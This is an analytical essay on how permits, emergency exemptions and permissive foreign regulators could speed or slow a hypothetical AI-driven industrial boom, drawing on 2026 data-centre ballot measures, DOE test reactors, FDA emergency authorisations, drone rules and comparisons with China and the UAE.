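Residents can stop a project even when every regulator is willing to approve it. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

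Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and land use.

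Forty-one localities are a tiny share of the roughly 20,000 that issue building permits, and opponents presumably chose places where they expected to win. A developer can also go to another county. But opposition extends well beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary statewide ban on new data centres.

Ohio also already has more than 200 data centres, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the opposition. Shulman expects places that refuse growth to change their minds once they see the gains elsewhere, but these voters lived near the industry, had seen some of the tax revenue and jobs, and still voted against having more of it. However, the gains so far are far smaller than the hundredfold rise in income he has in mind, and much of the money goes to companies and shareholders in other states.

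The votes are more worrying for data centres than for factories, which employ more people per unit of electricity. A factory staffed by robots would lose that advantage.

### Making power on site

A developer who generates power on site can avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Developers usually choose gas turbines because they run day and night and small ones arrive on trailers. OpenAI's large data centre in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant as well as a grid connection. A developer who builds a gas plant still needs an air permit, which should take a year or less, and has to order the turbines. Large new turbines now take several years to arrive, so delivery may take longer than the permit.

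xAI didn't wait for the air permit either. It argued that its turbines were temporary, and that no permit was necessary for equipment that stayed less than a year. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 turbines at the site, able to produce 422 megawatts. The centre, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue. Two weeks later the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and the centre appealed against it.

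The EPA adopted the opponents' view of the exemption in a January 2026 rule on turbines. By then xAI was already running more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for a second data centre. Mississippi's regulator had accepted that turbines on trailers needed no permit for their first year. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it would sue there too.

Colossus kept running throughout the dispute over its turbines. For a company in a hurry, breaking or stretching a permit rule may do far less harm than obeying it, at least where local officials want the project. But this is an unreliable way around site permits, because a bank is unlikely to finance a $10 billion plant on the assumption that nobody will enforce the law. Meanwhile, people who live nearby have to breathe the exhaust.

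Other developers have tried to connect directly to existing power plants. Amazon wanted to draw more power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for a data centre next to it. Two utilities objected that Amazon would depend on the grid for backup without paying its share, and in November 2024 FERC rejected the increase. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the region's grid operator, to write clear rules for such arrangements.

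On-site power suits the growth loop better than it suits a city, because a factory can shut down some of its machines when the sun sets or a turbine fails. It also makes slow approval of the power plant less of an obstacle. Blue Energy's planned project in Texas combines gas with a reactor of the Clinch River design, and a site like that could in principle run on gas until the reactor is licensed.

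### One design, many sites

A regulator approves a design once, but every copy needs a site. Suppose a design takes $R$ hours to review and each site takes $S$. The total for $n$ copies is

$$H = R + nS$$

If certifying a hypothetical reactor design takes $R$ = 100,000 hours and permitting each site takes $S$ = 10,000, certification accounts for 91% of the work for the first reactor and 9% of the total for 100 reactors. The more an economy grows by building copies of existing designs, the more site permits matter relative to product certification. A delay at every site also lowers the growth rate, because it recurs with each round of growth.

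The formula treats $S$ as fixed, and the argument depends largely on whether it would stay fixed. $S$ could fall, because an agency can study a whole region or type of project in one "programmatic" review, after which each site needs only a shorter review of its particular features. Clean Air Task Force found that these shorter reviews are faster than full statements, but agencies still seldom use them for low-carbon energy. In the best case, a site permit would become almost as automatic as the airworthiness certificate of a new aircraft from an approved factory.

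Site permits could also become harder to get as more projects are built. Developers take the easiest sites first, those with spare grid capacity, good roads and few neighbours. Later projects have to go where the grid has no spare capacity. Each project also gives opponents elsewhere practice and an example to cite, as seems to have happened with data centres. A type certificate avoids these problems because it covers every aircraft built to the approved design.

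### Building in empty or willing places

An industrial boom could happen far from where people live. Ordinary factories need workers, who need homes, schools and a tolerable commute. A factory run by robots could stand in a desert with its own solar panels, where nobody would see it, hear it or share a grid with it.

Space wouldn't be a problem for some time. Solar farms that generated as much electricity as the whole United States does now would cover roughly 56,000 square kilometres, less than 1% of the land in the 48 contiguous states. After four doublings they would cover about 12%, and empty land would be hard to find. But the economy would then be 16 times its current size, and most of what people mean by an industrial boom would already have happened.

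Much of the emptiest American land belongs to the federal government, including about 80% of Nevada, and building there requires federal permission and therefore environmental review. A project on a private field in Ohio may need no federal review, but neighbours may object to it. The recent changes to NEPA make federal land more attractive, as would a programmatic review of a whole desert region.

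Texas is perhaps the best compromise. Nearly all its land is private, and its counties have little power to zone land outside cities. Many developers have gone there. But Texas also shows the risk of relying on willing places, because data centres became an issue in its 2026 elections. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium on them until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). She may not get one, but a company planning a plant that takes four years to build now has to consider the possibility.

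Remote factories also need a way to move ore, machines and finished robots, and a new railway or pipeline crosses other people's land for its whole length. SunZia ran mostly through thinly populated country and still needed 15 years for its federal approvals. Trucks on existing roads avoid this problem but cost more. Putting the mine, smelter, power plant and factory on one large site also avoids it, and a single permission might cover them all. This works best where ore, water and sun are found together, and there are few such places.

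## Emergency waivers and legal exemptions

A government that wants something quickly can sometimes exempt it from ordinary approval. American law allows this mainly for testing, for the government's own equipment and in emergencies. Most of these exemptions do not extend to mass commercial use, but home Covid tests and small drones reached the mass market through them.

| Hardware | Who can set ordinary approval aside | Main limit | How much went through |
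|---|---|---|---|
| Test reactors | Energy Department | No commercial power | Five had started by early August 2026 |
| Military reactors | The president, for the armed forces | Military purpose | None yet under the current programme; 20 planned |
| Ventilators and Covid tests | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after an emergency declaration | Lasts only as long as the declaration | About 200,000 ventilators ordered in 2020; hundreds of millions of home tests |
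| Experimental aircraft | FAA | No paying passengers or cargo | Roughly 30,000 home-built aircraft |
| Military aircraft | Each armed service | Government use | About 13,000 in service |
| Passenger spacecraft | Congress, which bars most FAA rules on passenger safety | Passengers must accept the risk in writing | Fewer than 200 passengers by the end of 2025 |
| Farm buildings | State legislatures | Farm use | No national count, but very common |
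| Small commercial drones | FAA | Weight, height and distance from the pilot | Hundreds of thousands |

### Test reactors under the Energy Department

A private company normally needs an NRC licence to run a reactor, but the Energy Department does not. *Beyond the NRC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, attributes this to the Atomic Energy Act, which does not count the department as a "person" and also exempts reactors that contractors run on its behalf. A later law limits the exemption by keeping the NRC in control of any reactor that is part of a utility's power system or is used to demonstrate commercial suitability. For decades the department rarely used the exemption, and then mostly for research reactors.

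In May 2025 President Trump signed *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that told the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The order got around the restriction on commercial demonstrations by classing such tests as research to establish "fundamental technological viability", as long as the reactors produced no commercial power.

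The Department of Energy chose 11 projects in August 2025. The companies had to pay for construction, testing and dismantling themselves, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). The department also shortened its own procedure from 17 steps to 11, according to its *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026).

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline. *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a presentation by Garrish, who heads the department's nuclear office, lists the dates and power levels.

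| Reactor | Preliminary safety approval | Criticality | Highest heat output by early July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | January 2026 | 4 June | Under 100 watts |
| Valar Ward 250 | February 2026 | 18 June | 100 kilowatts |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 22 May 2026 | 30 June | Under 1 watt |
| Aalo-X | 3 March 2026 | 4 July | Under 10 watts |

The programme met its target, although only Valar's reactor was outside the national laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that the other three ran at Idaho National Laboratory and that Unity came through a second scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

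Three of the four reactors produced less heat than an old-fashioned light bulb. Valar's reactor generated about 10 kilowatts of electricity, which ran a small Nvidia computer, according to Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026). A large power reactor produces about 30,000 times as much heat as Valar's did. Experts cited in Acharya and Tamborrino's *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (2026) think it could be years before small reactors supply much electricity.

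A fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves in Texas, had reached criticality by early August (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US test reactors achieve milestones*). It is also a low-power machine, built to prepare for making medical and industrial isotopes. The Launch Pad took on 13 more projects that month (Patel, 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*). Antares plans to test an electricity-generating reactor in 2027 and had received an initial approval for it by October (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). Aalo wants to run its reactor at its full 30 megawatts of heat the same year. Those tests will give much better evidence of whether the department can approve powerful reactors quickly.

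Still, the programme has already weakened Dourado's 2024 complaint that nuclear companies couldn't learn from rough prototypes. Valar broke ground in rural Utah in September 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and its reactor was critical nine months later. The Energy Department already had the legal power when Dourado spoke, but it lacked a president who wanted to use it this way.

These few months aren't directly comparable with the NRC's 16 to 23 months for large reactors, because a reactor that makes less than a watt of heat builds up very little radioactive material and needs no cooling, so there is less to review. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of nuclear power, called the programme "an attempt to subvert the laws and regulations" on commercial nuclear power, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, and complained that it restricted transparency.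 The NRC has reviewed safety separately since 1975 so that the people who promote reactors don't also approve them, but under the 2025 order the department gives each applicant a team to help it and later decides whether its reactor is safe.

### Who may sell the power

The Energy Department can't use its exemption to license power stations. The department may sell energy that its facilities produce incidentally, according to Orrick. But lawyers haven't settled whether a private partner could sell it on the department's behalf, who would keep the money, or how much a reactor could sell before electricity became its main purpose and the NRC took over regulation.

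The companies therefore expect to need NRC licences eventually. Valar must get one before it generates power commercially, and Deep Fission, which plans reactors at the bottom of mile-deep boreholes, intends to turn its test unit in Kansas into a licensed commercial one. The NRC's October rule lets them reuse their test data, but *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Atomic Insights' *Potential next step after demonstrating a reactor under DOE authorization* suggests an intermediate step, an NRC research and development licence, for which the law requires the agency to regulate as little as it can.

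The armed forces have more freedom because, with the president's authorisation, they can run a reactor for military purposes without an NRC licence. Ponangi and Haemer (2026), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, argue that the forces keep this exemption even if they sell surplus electricity to the grid. In their view, only the reactor's purpose matters, and the military department decides whether that purpose is military. Orrick thinks civilian sales must remain incidental. If Ponangi and Haemer are right, the forces could sell a good deal of power to civilians without applying to the NRC.

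The military doesn't always use the exemption. The Air Force plans a five-megawatt reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska and expects the project to go through the NRC. A private company will own the reactor and sell power to the base under a long contract. Ponangi and Haemer found no official explanation for the choice, but they point to a 2018 law that called for a "licensed" reactor.

The Army is using its exemption. A second order of May 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), required it to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. In August 2026 the Army picked five companies to build microreactors at five bases in a $2.2 billion programme called Janus, according to *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (World Nuclear News, 2026). *Army selects 5 companies to build nuclear microreactors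 on bases* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Army plans 20 reactors in all. Even if each produced 20 megawatts, about the upper limit for a microreactor, together they would produce less than half as much as one large power reactor.

Developers that avoid the NRC still face other obstacles. Novelly notes a shortage of uranium enrichment capacity. The Price-Anderson Act gives companies with an NRC licence standard protection against the cost of a nuclear accident, but Orrick warns that Janus developers won't get this automatically and will have to negotiate their own cover.

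### Ventilators and tests in the pandemic

The FDA can authorise an unapproved medical device in an emergency if the device "may be effective", its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. This requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies such authorisation, and for civilian use the emergency must involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat.

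The secretary made the declaration for ventilators on 24 March 2020, and the FDA issued a general authorisation the same day. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a new ventilator in 37 days and had it authorised by the end of April. But most of the ventilators produced were based on existing designs. General Motors had never made a ventilator, but it worked with a specialist company, Ventec, to simplify a machine that the FDA had already cleared, and together they built 30,000 in about five months. The government ordered about 200,000 ventilators that year. Most went into storage, because hospitals needed fewer than officials had feared.

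Covid tests went much further into ordinary commerce. The FDA authorised more than 400 tests and sample-collection products, and pharmacies sold hundreds of millions of home tests. The agency's loosest policy, which let companies sell antibody tests without prior review, lasted only a few weeks in 2020. Many of those tests were inaccurate, and in May the FDA started requiring applications again. In 2023 it published a plan to end the emergency system and require makers who wanted to keep selling their tests to apply for ordinary approval.

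### Aircraft and spacecraft

An experimental airworthiness certificate lets someone fly an aircraft that has no type certificate. The FAA issues these certificates for purposes such as research, exhibitions, air races and amateur building. The holder can't carry passengers or cargo for payment, and the FAA usually keeps early test flights away from crowded areas. Boom Supersonic, Dourado's former employer, used one for its XB-1 demonstrator, which broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and was retired after 13 flights. Boom's planned airliner still needs a type certificate. Aircraft developers have long had this freedom to test, which reactor developers got only in 2025.

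Amateur building is the one experimental category that has produced aircraft in large numbers. Customers of Van's Aircraft, an Oregon company, have finished and flown more than 11,000 of its kits. But amateurs must do more than half of the construction themselves, for education or recreation. Van's can mass-produce the parts but can't sell the finished aeroplane under this exemption, so a robot factory could not use it to build complete aircraft.

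The armed services approve their own aircraft and don't need FAA certification. This has allowed production on a scale that no test exemption would. The F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006, and its makers had delivered nearly 1,000 by the time the Pentagon formally approved full-rate production in March 2024. An airliner manufacturer couldn't have delivered hundreds of aircraft to airlines while official testing continued. But the F-35 took 17 years from first flight to reach that decision even though no civilian regulator was involved, and many early aircraft needed expensive modifications. When the services retire an aircraft, the FAA can approve it for limited civilian jobs such as firefighting, but the new owner can't use it for airline service.

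Commercial spaceflight has a different kind of exemption, which does allow paying customers, though all the passengers so far would fit in a single wide-body airliner. The FAA licenses each launch to protect people on the ground, but since 2004 Congress has barred it from writing most rules for the safety of those on board. The company must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must consent. The FAA can still act against a design feature or practice that has caused, or nearly caused, a serious injury. Congress meant the ban to last eight years, so that the industry could gain experience before regulators wrote rules. It has extended the ban repeatedly, and the ban is now due to end in 2028.

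### Farm and temporary buildings

Many American states exempt farm buildings from their building codes. Ohio exempts buildings used to farm the land they stand on, unless they are also used for retail trade. Pennsylvania exempts barns and grain stores, but not spaces where people live or where workers process or package farm products. A farmer there can put up a huge hay shed without a building permit under the state code, but needs one for a small packing plant. The exemption is permanent and widely used by commercial farms, but it covers almost no manufacturing.

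Rules for temporary buildings give builders less leeway. The International Building Code lets a local official allow a temporary structure for up to 180 days and extend that period for good reason, but the structure must still meet the requirements for strength, fire safety and exits. Tesla's tent in California needed a city permit, which is not unusual for a temporary structure.

### Where the exemptions stop

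Most of these cases fit the suspicion that governments waive approval for tests, their own use and emergencies, but not for ordinary mass production. Vehicle safety law caps the number of vehicles that can be exempted. When the robotics company Nuro wanted to run delivery vehicles without mirrors or a windscreen in 2020, NHTSA could exempt only 2,500 a year for two years, and Nuro used far fewer than that.

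Drones are the clearest example of an exemption granted without a war or pandemic. The FAA once treated almost all commercial drone flights as illegal unless the drone had an airworthiness approval, which hardly any did. In 2012 Congress let the transport secretary waive that requirement. The FAA granted the first exemptions to film-makers in September 2014 and had issued more than 5,000 by the middle of 2016. Thousands of companies wanted to use drones, and deciding their applications one at a time had become impractical, so that August the FAA replaced the exemptions with a general rule. Anyone with a remote pilot's certificate can now fly a drone of less than 25 kilograms commercially, within set limits, and the drone needs no airworthiness certificate.

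These exemptions seem to depend more on who bears the risk than on whether the use is commercial. They are broad when the danger falls mainly on people who chose it, such as amateur pilots and space tourists, or when the machine is too light to do much damage. They are narrow for airliners and power reactors, whose failure could kill passengers who can't judge the risk or neighbours who never agreed to it. Military equipment and emergency devices are partial exceptions, since other people may bear the risk, but the government believes that going without them would be more dangerous.

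On this reading, much of the growth loop has a good chance of being exempted. A robot that breaks down in a locked desert factory mostly costs its owner money, so a government could exempt the site without putting outsiders in much danger. A chemical plant or a full-size reactor would be harder to exempt.

### Would an industrial boom be enough?

An economic boom, however valuable, is not grounds for using some of these powers. The FDA's emergency power, for example, requires a particular kind of threat, and faster growth isn't one. Other powers don't require a crisis, so anyone can apply for an experimental certificate for an aircraft today.

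The military and energy powers lie in between, because they depend on what a president calls national security, and the Trump administration has already applied that label to AI. The order that set the Army's 2028 deadline also directed the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres at or linked to the department's sites as critical defence facilities, where appropriate. It required the department to use every available legal power to approve privately funded reactors at those sites to power the data centres, with the first operating within 30 months. The United States was not fighting a major war at the time. Rivalry with other countries was part of the stated motive, so a boom that seemed to decide that rivalry would probably strengthen the case for using these powers.

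A president can also declare an emergency on economic grounds. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing the needs of manufacturing and advanced technology among other things. The Interior Department then introduced emergency procedures and finished the environmental review of a Utah uranium mine in less than two weeks. But the declaration left wind and solar off its list of favoured energy sources, even though solar is the most obvious replacement for a delayed reactor. Emergency powers help the projects a government likes, which may not be the ones a fast-growing economy needs most.

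They also leave the underlying laws in place. The president could declare that a test reactor was research, but couldn't repeal the NRC's authority over utility power stations. A court might reject a claim that a commercial power plant was a defence project, although judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

Government ownership may be the most scalable exemption. Cities generally can't require building permits for federal buildings, and federal agencies can choose to build or buy almost anything. The government owned Willow Run, the wartime bomber factory, and Ford ran it. A government that wanted robot factories quickly could build them on its own land and hire companies to operate them. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, goes part of the way by offering federal land for data centres that use more than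 100 megawatts. However, private buildings on leased federal land have a weaker claim to immunity from local rules, and government ownership of a large part of industry would be a big political change.

Test exemptions do relatively little for growth once a boom is under way. They let a company try a new design sooner, but that wait happens only once per design. An economy that grows by building many copies of each design also needs permission for the copies, which a test exemption doesn't give. Under the reactor pilot programme, even the first commercial unit still needs NRC approval.

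In an industrial boom, governments would therefore probably permit prototypes, and projects with a plausible military use, within a year or two. Wider commercial permission would take a new law or a general rule. For drones, which are small and fairly harmless, that process took four and a half years from the act of Congress. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take close to that long to double for the first time, so a government that began rewriting its rules at the start of a boom could finish before growth reached full speed. If it waited until permits ran short, the economy might be ready to double several times while the rule was still being drafted.

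## Permissive countries and competition between governments

A company that can't get an exemption at home can look for a country that will approve its project sooner. China builds hardware that the United States delays, but its regulators don't always decide faster. Its advantage comes mainly from building quickly and repeatedly. Small permissive countries have attracted much less of this work, partly because they depend on larger countries for equipment and customers.

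### Reactors in three countries

| Reactor | Wait for permission to build | First concrete to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | 46 months | 10 years 4 months |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | 19 months | 8 years 9 months |
| Changjiang 3, China | 7 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Jinqimen 1, China | 19 months | Not finished |

The American and Emirati waits run from application to licence. The NRC received the Vogtle application in March 2008 and let some foundation work start in August 2009. Its *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* dates the full licences to February 2012. The Emirati dates come from *Regulatory Licenses*, a list published by ENEC, the state company that owns Barakah.

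The Chinese waits are counted from a later point in the process, when the cabinet approves a project. Nuclear Engineering International's *China approves 10 new reactors* reports that the builder then needs a construction licence from the nuclear safety regulator. Jinqimen got cabinet approval in December 2023 and its licence in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction Permit Granted for New Chinese Plant* (2025). Much of the planning happens before the cabinet decides, so these figures understate the full wait. Even so, Jinqimen waited about as long as the three American projects that received permits in 2026.

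China's advantage is clearer in construction and in the number of projects. Builders poured the first concrete for Changjiang 3 in March 2021, and the reactor entered commercial operation in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) reports that the cabinet has approved 49 reactors since 2022, the latest eight at about $3 billion each. That is about ten a year, and most are copies of one design.

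Finished reactors can wait months to start up in China too. Taipingling 2 completed its hot tests, which run the systems at operating temperature and pressure without fuel, in July 2025. It received its operating licence nine months later and was supplying the grid by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*. Its sister unit took 17 months from the end of hot tests to reach a chain reaction. Technical problems may explain some of the delay.

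The AP1000, the American reactor used at Vogtle, is the best test of whether a blocked design gets built elsewhere. The NRC certified one version in 2006, then spent years reviewing an amended one with a shield building better able to withstand an aircraft crash. China started building the earlier version at Sanmen in April 2009, almost four years before builders poured the first nuclear concrete at Vogtle. Construction at Sanmen took more than nine years, partly because of faulty coolant pumps. China got its first AP1000 nearly five years before the United States did, mostly because it started earlier.

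New designs are slow to enter operation in China as well. The ACP100, a small reactor on the island of Hainan, passed a safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2016, but construction began only in 2021. It was still undergoing hot tests in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026).

### New aircraft in China

China was the first country to certify a pilotless passenger aircraft. In October 2023, its aviation regulator issued a type certificate for the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang, 33 months after accepting the application. The regulator wrote special conditions for the aircraft, much as the FAA does for novel features. EHang got a production certificate six months after the type certificate, and in March 2025 two companies received permission to carry paying passengers on short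 sightseeing flights.

By comparison, the American company Joby agreed with the FAA in 2020 on the rules for certifying its piloted air taxi and still had no type certificate at the end of 2025. Joby's aircraft carries more people much farther, so the FAA has more to check. But China had permitted a product that no American company could yet sell.

China has been no faster with airliners. COMAC, a state-owned manufacturer, applied for a type certificate for its C919 in 2010, first flew it in 2017 and received approval in September 2022. It took 64 months to get from first flight to approval, the same as the MAX 10 and more than three times as long as the 787. COMAC's inexperience probably explains much of the delay. Chinese rules for large aircraft closely follow the American ones, so moving an airliner project to China would not avoid most of the tests.

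Chinese airlines can fly the C919 at home, but an airline elsewhere can register one only if its country's regulator accepts the design. In April 2025 the head of the EU's aviation regulator said that European certification would take another three to six years. Chinese approval can therefore let a manufacturer sell aircraft for domestic flights in China long before it can sell them to most of the world.

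### The Emirates as a test case

Shulman's example of a regulatory haven is the United Arab Emirates. Its only nuclear plant, Barakah, shows how it has handled dangerous hardware so far.

The Emirati regulator licensed construction in 19 months but took almost five years to approve operation. According to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*, the regulator reviewed a 14,000-page application, made more than 185 inspections and requested about 2,000 additional pieces of information. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives generation licence* reports that ENEC had declared construction complete in March 2018. Permission to load fuel came 23 months later. Part of the delay occurred because the operator was still training its staff. ENEC had promised electricity by 2017 in its *Official Statement in Response to Construction License Award from FANR*, but commercial operation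 began in 2021.

The identical second reactor needed only about 59 further requests for information, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator issues second Barakah operating licence*. Its licence still came 13 months after the first.

The Emirates had good reasons to be strict. It was buying a South Korean design that contained American technology, and it had to persuade both countries that it could run a reactor safely. It copied the strict regulators rather than offering looser rules, and it hired a former chief of the NRC's staff to lead its own regulator. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it also gave up the right to enrich uranium.

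The Barakah case shows that a small country's willingness may not be enough when it has to import the hardware. It doesn't refute Shulman, because the Emirates stood to get only about a quarter of its electricity from the four reactors, a far smaller reward than he has in mind.

The Emirates' size is another problem, because it produces only about 0.5% of world output. Suppose its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would take about six and a half years to pass 30%, by which time Emirati output would have risen 93-fold. If electricity use rose as much, generating it all with solar panels would take roughly 200,000 square kilometres, more than twice the country's area. The Emirates could start an industrial explosion, but it would need gas, more reactors or its neighbours' deserts to sustain it until world growth passed 30%. If China's economy, which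 produces about 17% of world output, doubled every year instead, world growth would pass 30% after about a year.

### What a haven needs besides permission

| Need | What the Emirates has | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Gas, four reactors and strong sun | Land, and imported panels and batteries |
| Chips | Imports, mainly of American designs | US export licences |
| Machine tools and robots | Imports | Controls by the main producers, including China, Japan and Germany |
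| Skilled operators | A mostly foreign workforce | Recruitment and training, until AI can do the work |
| Security | Air defences and American protection | Missiles, drones and the closure of shipping lanes |
| Export markets | Large ports and free-trade zones | Tariffs and foreign product rules |

Energy is the easiest of these to solve. Masdar, a state-owned Emirati company, is building a solar farm, due in 2027, with enough batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* notes that analysts often attribute the UAE's success in AI to state support, plentiful capital and cheap electricity.

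The Emirates depends much more on Washington for chips. It can approve a data centre in a week, but it needs American consent to buy the chips to fill it. When Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security conditions.

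An attack could also undo the benefit of quick approval. Drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil-processing plant in 2019 and briefly halved the country's oil output. A dense cluster of robot factories would be a similar target.

A haven can use reactors, factory buildings, mining trucks and machine tools without another government's approval, because they can all stay inside its borders. The growth loop consists mostly of such hardware. The haven could then export metals, chemicals and basic components, which generally need less approval than finished machines. Robots sold in the European Union, however, would have to meet the Machinery Regulation wherever they were built. Exporters often design everything to the strictest large market's rules because making one version is cheaper than making two, but a factory making robots for its own expansion would not have that reason to comply.

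### Havens that worked and havens that stayed small

Merchant shipping is probably the most successful haven. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, largely because they offer low taxes and let owners hire crews from anywhere. Ships can serve any port whatever flag they fly. But ports inspect foreign ships, and international treaties set the main safety standards, so owners escape only some of the rules. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan build most of the ships.

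The drone company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, several years before the FAA allowed it to run a comparable commercial service in the United States. Experience in Africa helped Zipline make its case to the FAA, which fits Shulman's expectation that a haven would influence stricter countries. But Zipline kept designing and making its drones in California, so the industry did not move to Rwanda.

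Honduras went further in 2013 with a law allowing zones to write much of their own regulation. Próspera, the best-known zone, let companies choose the rules of various other countries or propose their own. It attracted medical clinics offering experimental treatments, but no heavy industry. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. If a factory takes years to pay for itself, investors have to consider whether its permission will last that long.

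Companies that move operations abroad sometimes still need approval from their home regulator. Rocket Lab launches most of its rockets from New Zealand, but because it is an American company, it still needs an FAA licence for each launch or series of launches.

The rewards in all these cases were modest, so the cases are better evidence of why a haven can fail to grow even when it grants permission than of how governments would react to an industrial explosion.

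### Why Britain's bans failed

Erdil and Besiroglu, drawing on a 1977 study by the historian David Jeremy, describe Britain's bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. The bans failed partly because people carried much of the technology in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.

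Modern equipment can be much harder to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and contains around 100,000 parts. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype by 2025, with help from former ASML employees, but had not yet made working chips with it. The export control delayed China by years, even though, as in Slater's day, it did not stop people from carrying knowledge abroad.

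Slater's machines started about 19 years after Richard Arkwright's first water-powered mill in England. Such a delay would matter far more in an industrial explosion. If the leading economy doubled every year, a three-year delay would let it grow eightfold before the follower began. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* similarly argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed and would not accelerate with the leading economy. This argument assumes that the follower's AI systems couldn't speed up the copying.

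### Rivalry as a reason to approve faster

American officials now routinely cite foreign competition when they loosen approval rules. In one of his nuclear orders of May 2025, President Trump mentioned a global race to dominate AI and complained that 87% of reactors installed since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries, meaning Russia and China. The White House contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid in its AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, and called for quicker permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.

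The administration has motives besides rivalry, since it has not given wind and solar power the same help even though China is building both very quickly. Still, rivalry gives supporters of faster approval an argument they would lack if cheaper electricity were the only benefit.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this reasoning as applied to AI, calling it the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that a country that wins a race without safeguards would quickly lose control of the technology as it spread. The objection is weaker for power plants, because a country gets the electricity even if its rival builds just as many. It applies better to rules that prevent accidents, since two countries that both drop them may end up with more danger and no lead.

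### Would authoritarian countries have an advantage?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies because they can reinvest more of their output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to build advanced AI.

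A country's saving rate could affect its growth more than its permit delays do. With Binder's maximum growth rate, the fixed-delay equation gives growth of 52% a year for a hypothetical country that reinvests 80% of its output and waits one year for approval of all new capital. A country that reinvests half and waits three years grows by 23%. Cutting the second country's wait to one year would raise its growth to 34%, closing less than half the gap. China currently invests about 40% of its output and the United States about 20%.

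There is some evidence that the advantage already exists. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that non-democracies have grown faster this century, through more investment, manufacturing and trade, and that the pattern doesn't depend on the United States and China. But many of these countries were catching up by adopting existing technology, which is hard to separate from the effect of their political systems. Slower growth in a rich democracy is also weak evidence of what it would do if it could double its output in a year.

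The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that authoritarian governments can simply force new technology on their people. In *China's biggest weakness on AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), he reports that Chinese regulators suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles after robotaxis failed in large numbers in Wuhan, where taxi drivers had long objected to them. A Chinese court also ruled that a company couldn't dismiss a worker merely because AI had taken over his job. Frey attributes this caution to China's weak welfare system, which gives people who lose their jobs little support. Public social spending is about 10% of GDP, less than half the average for rich countries.

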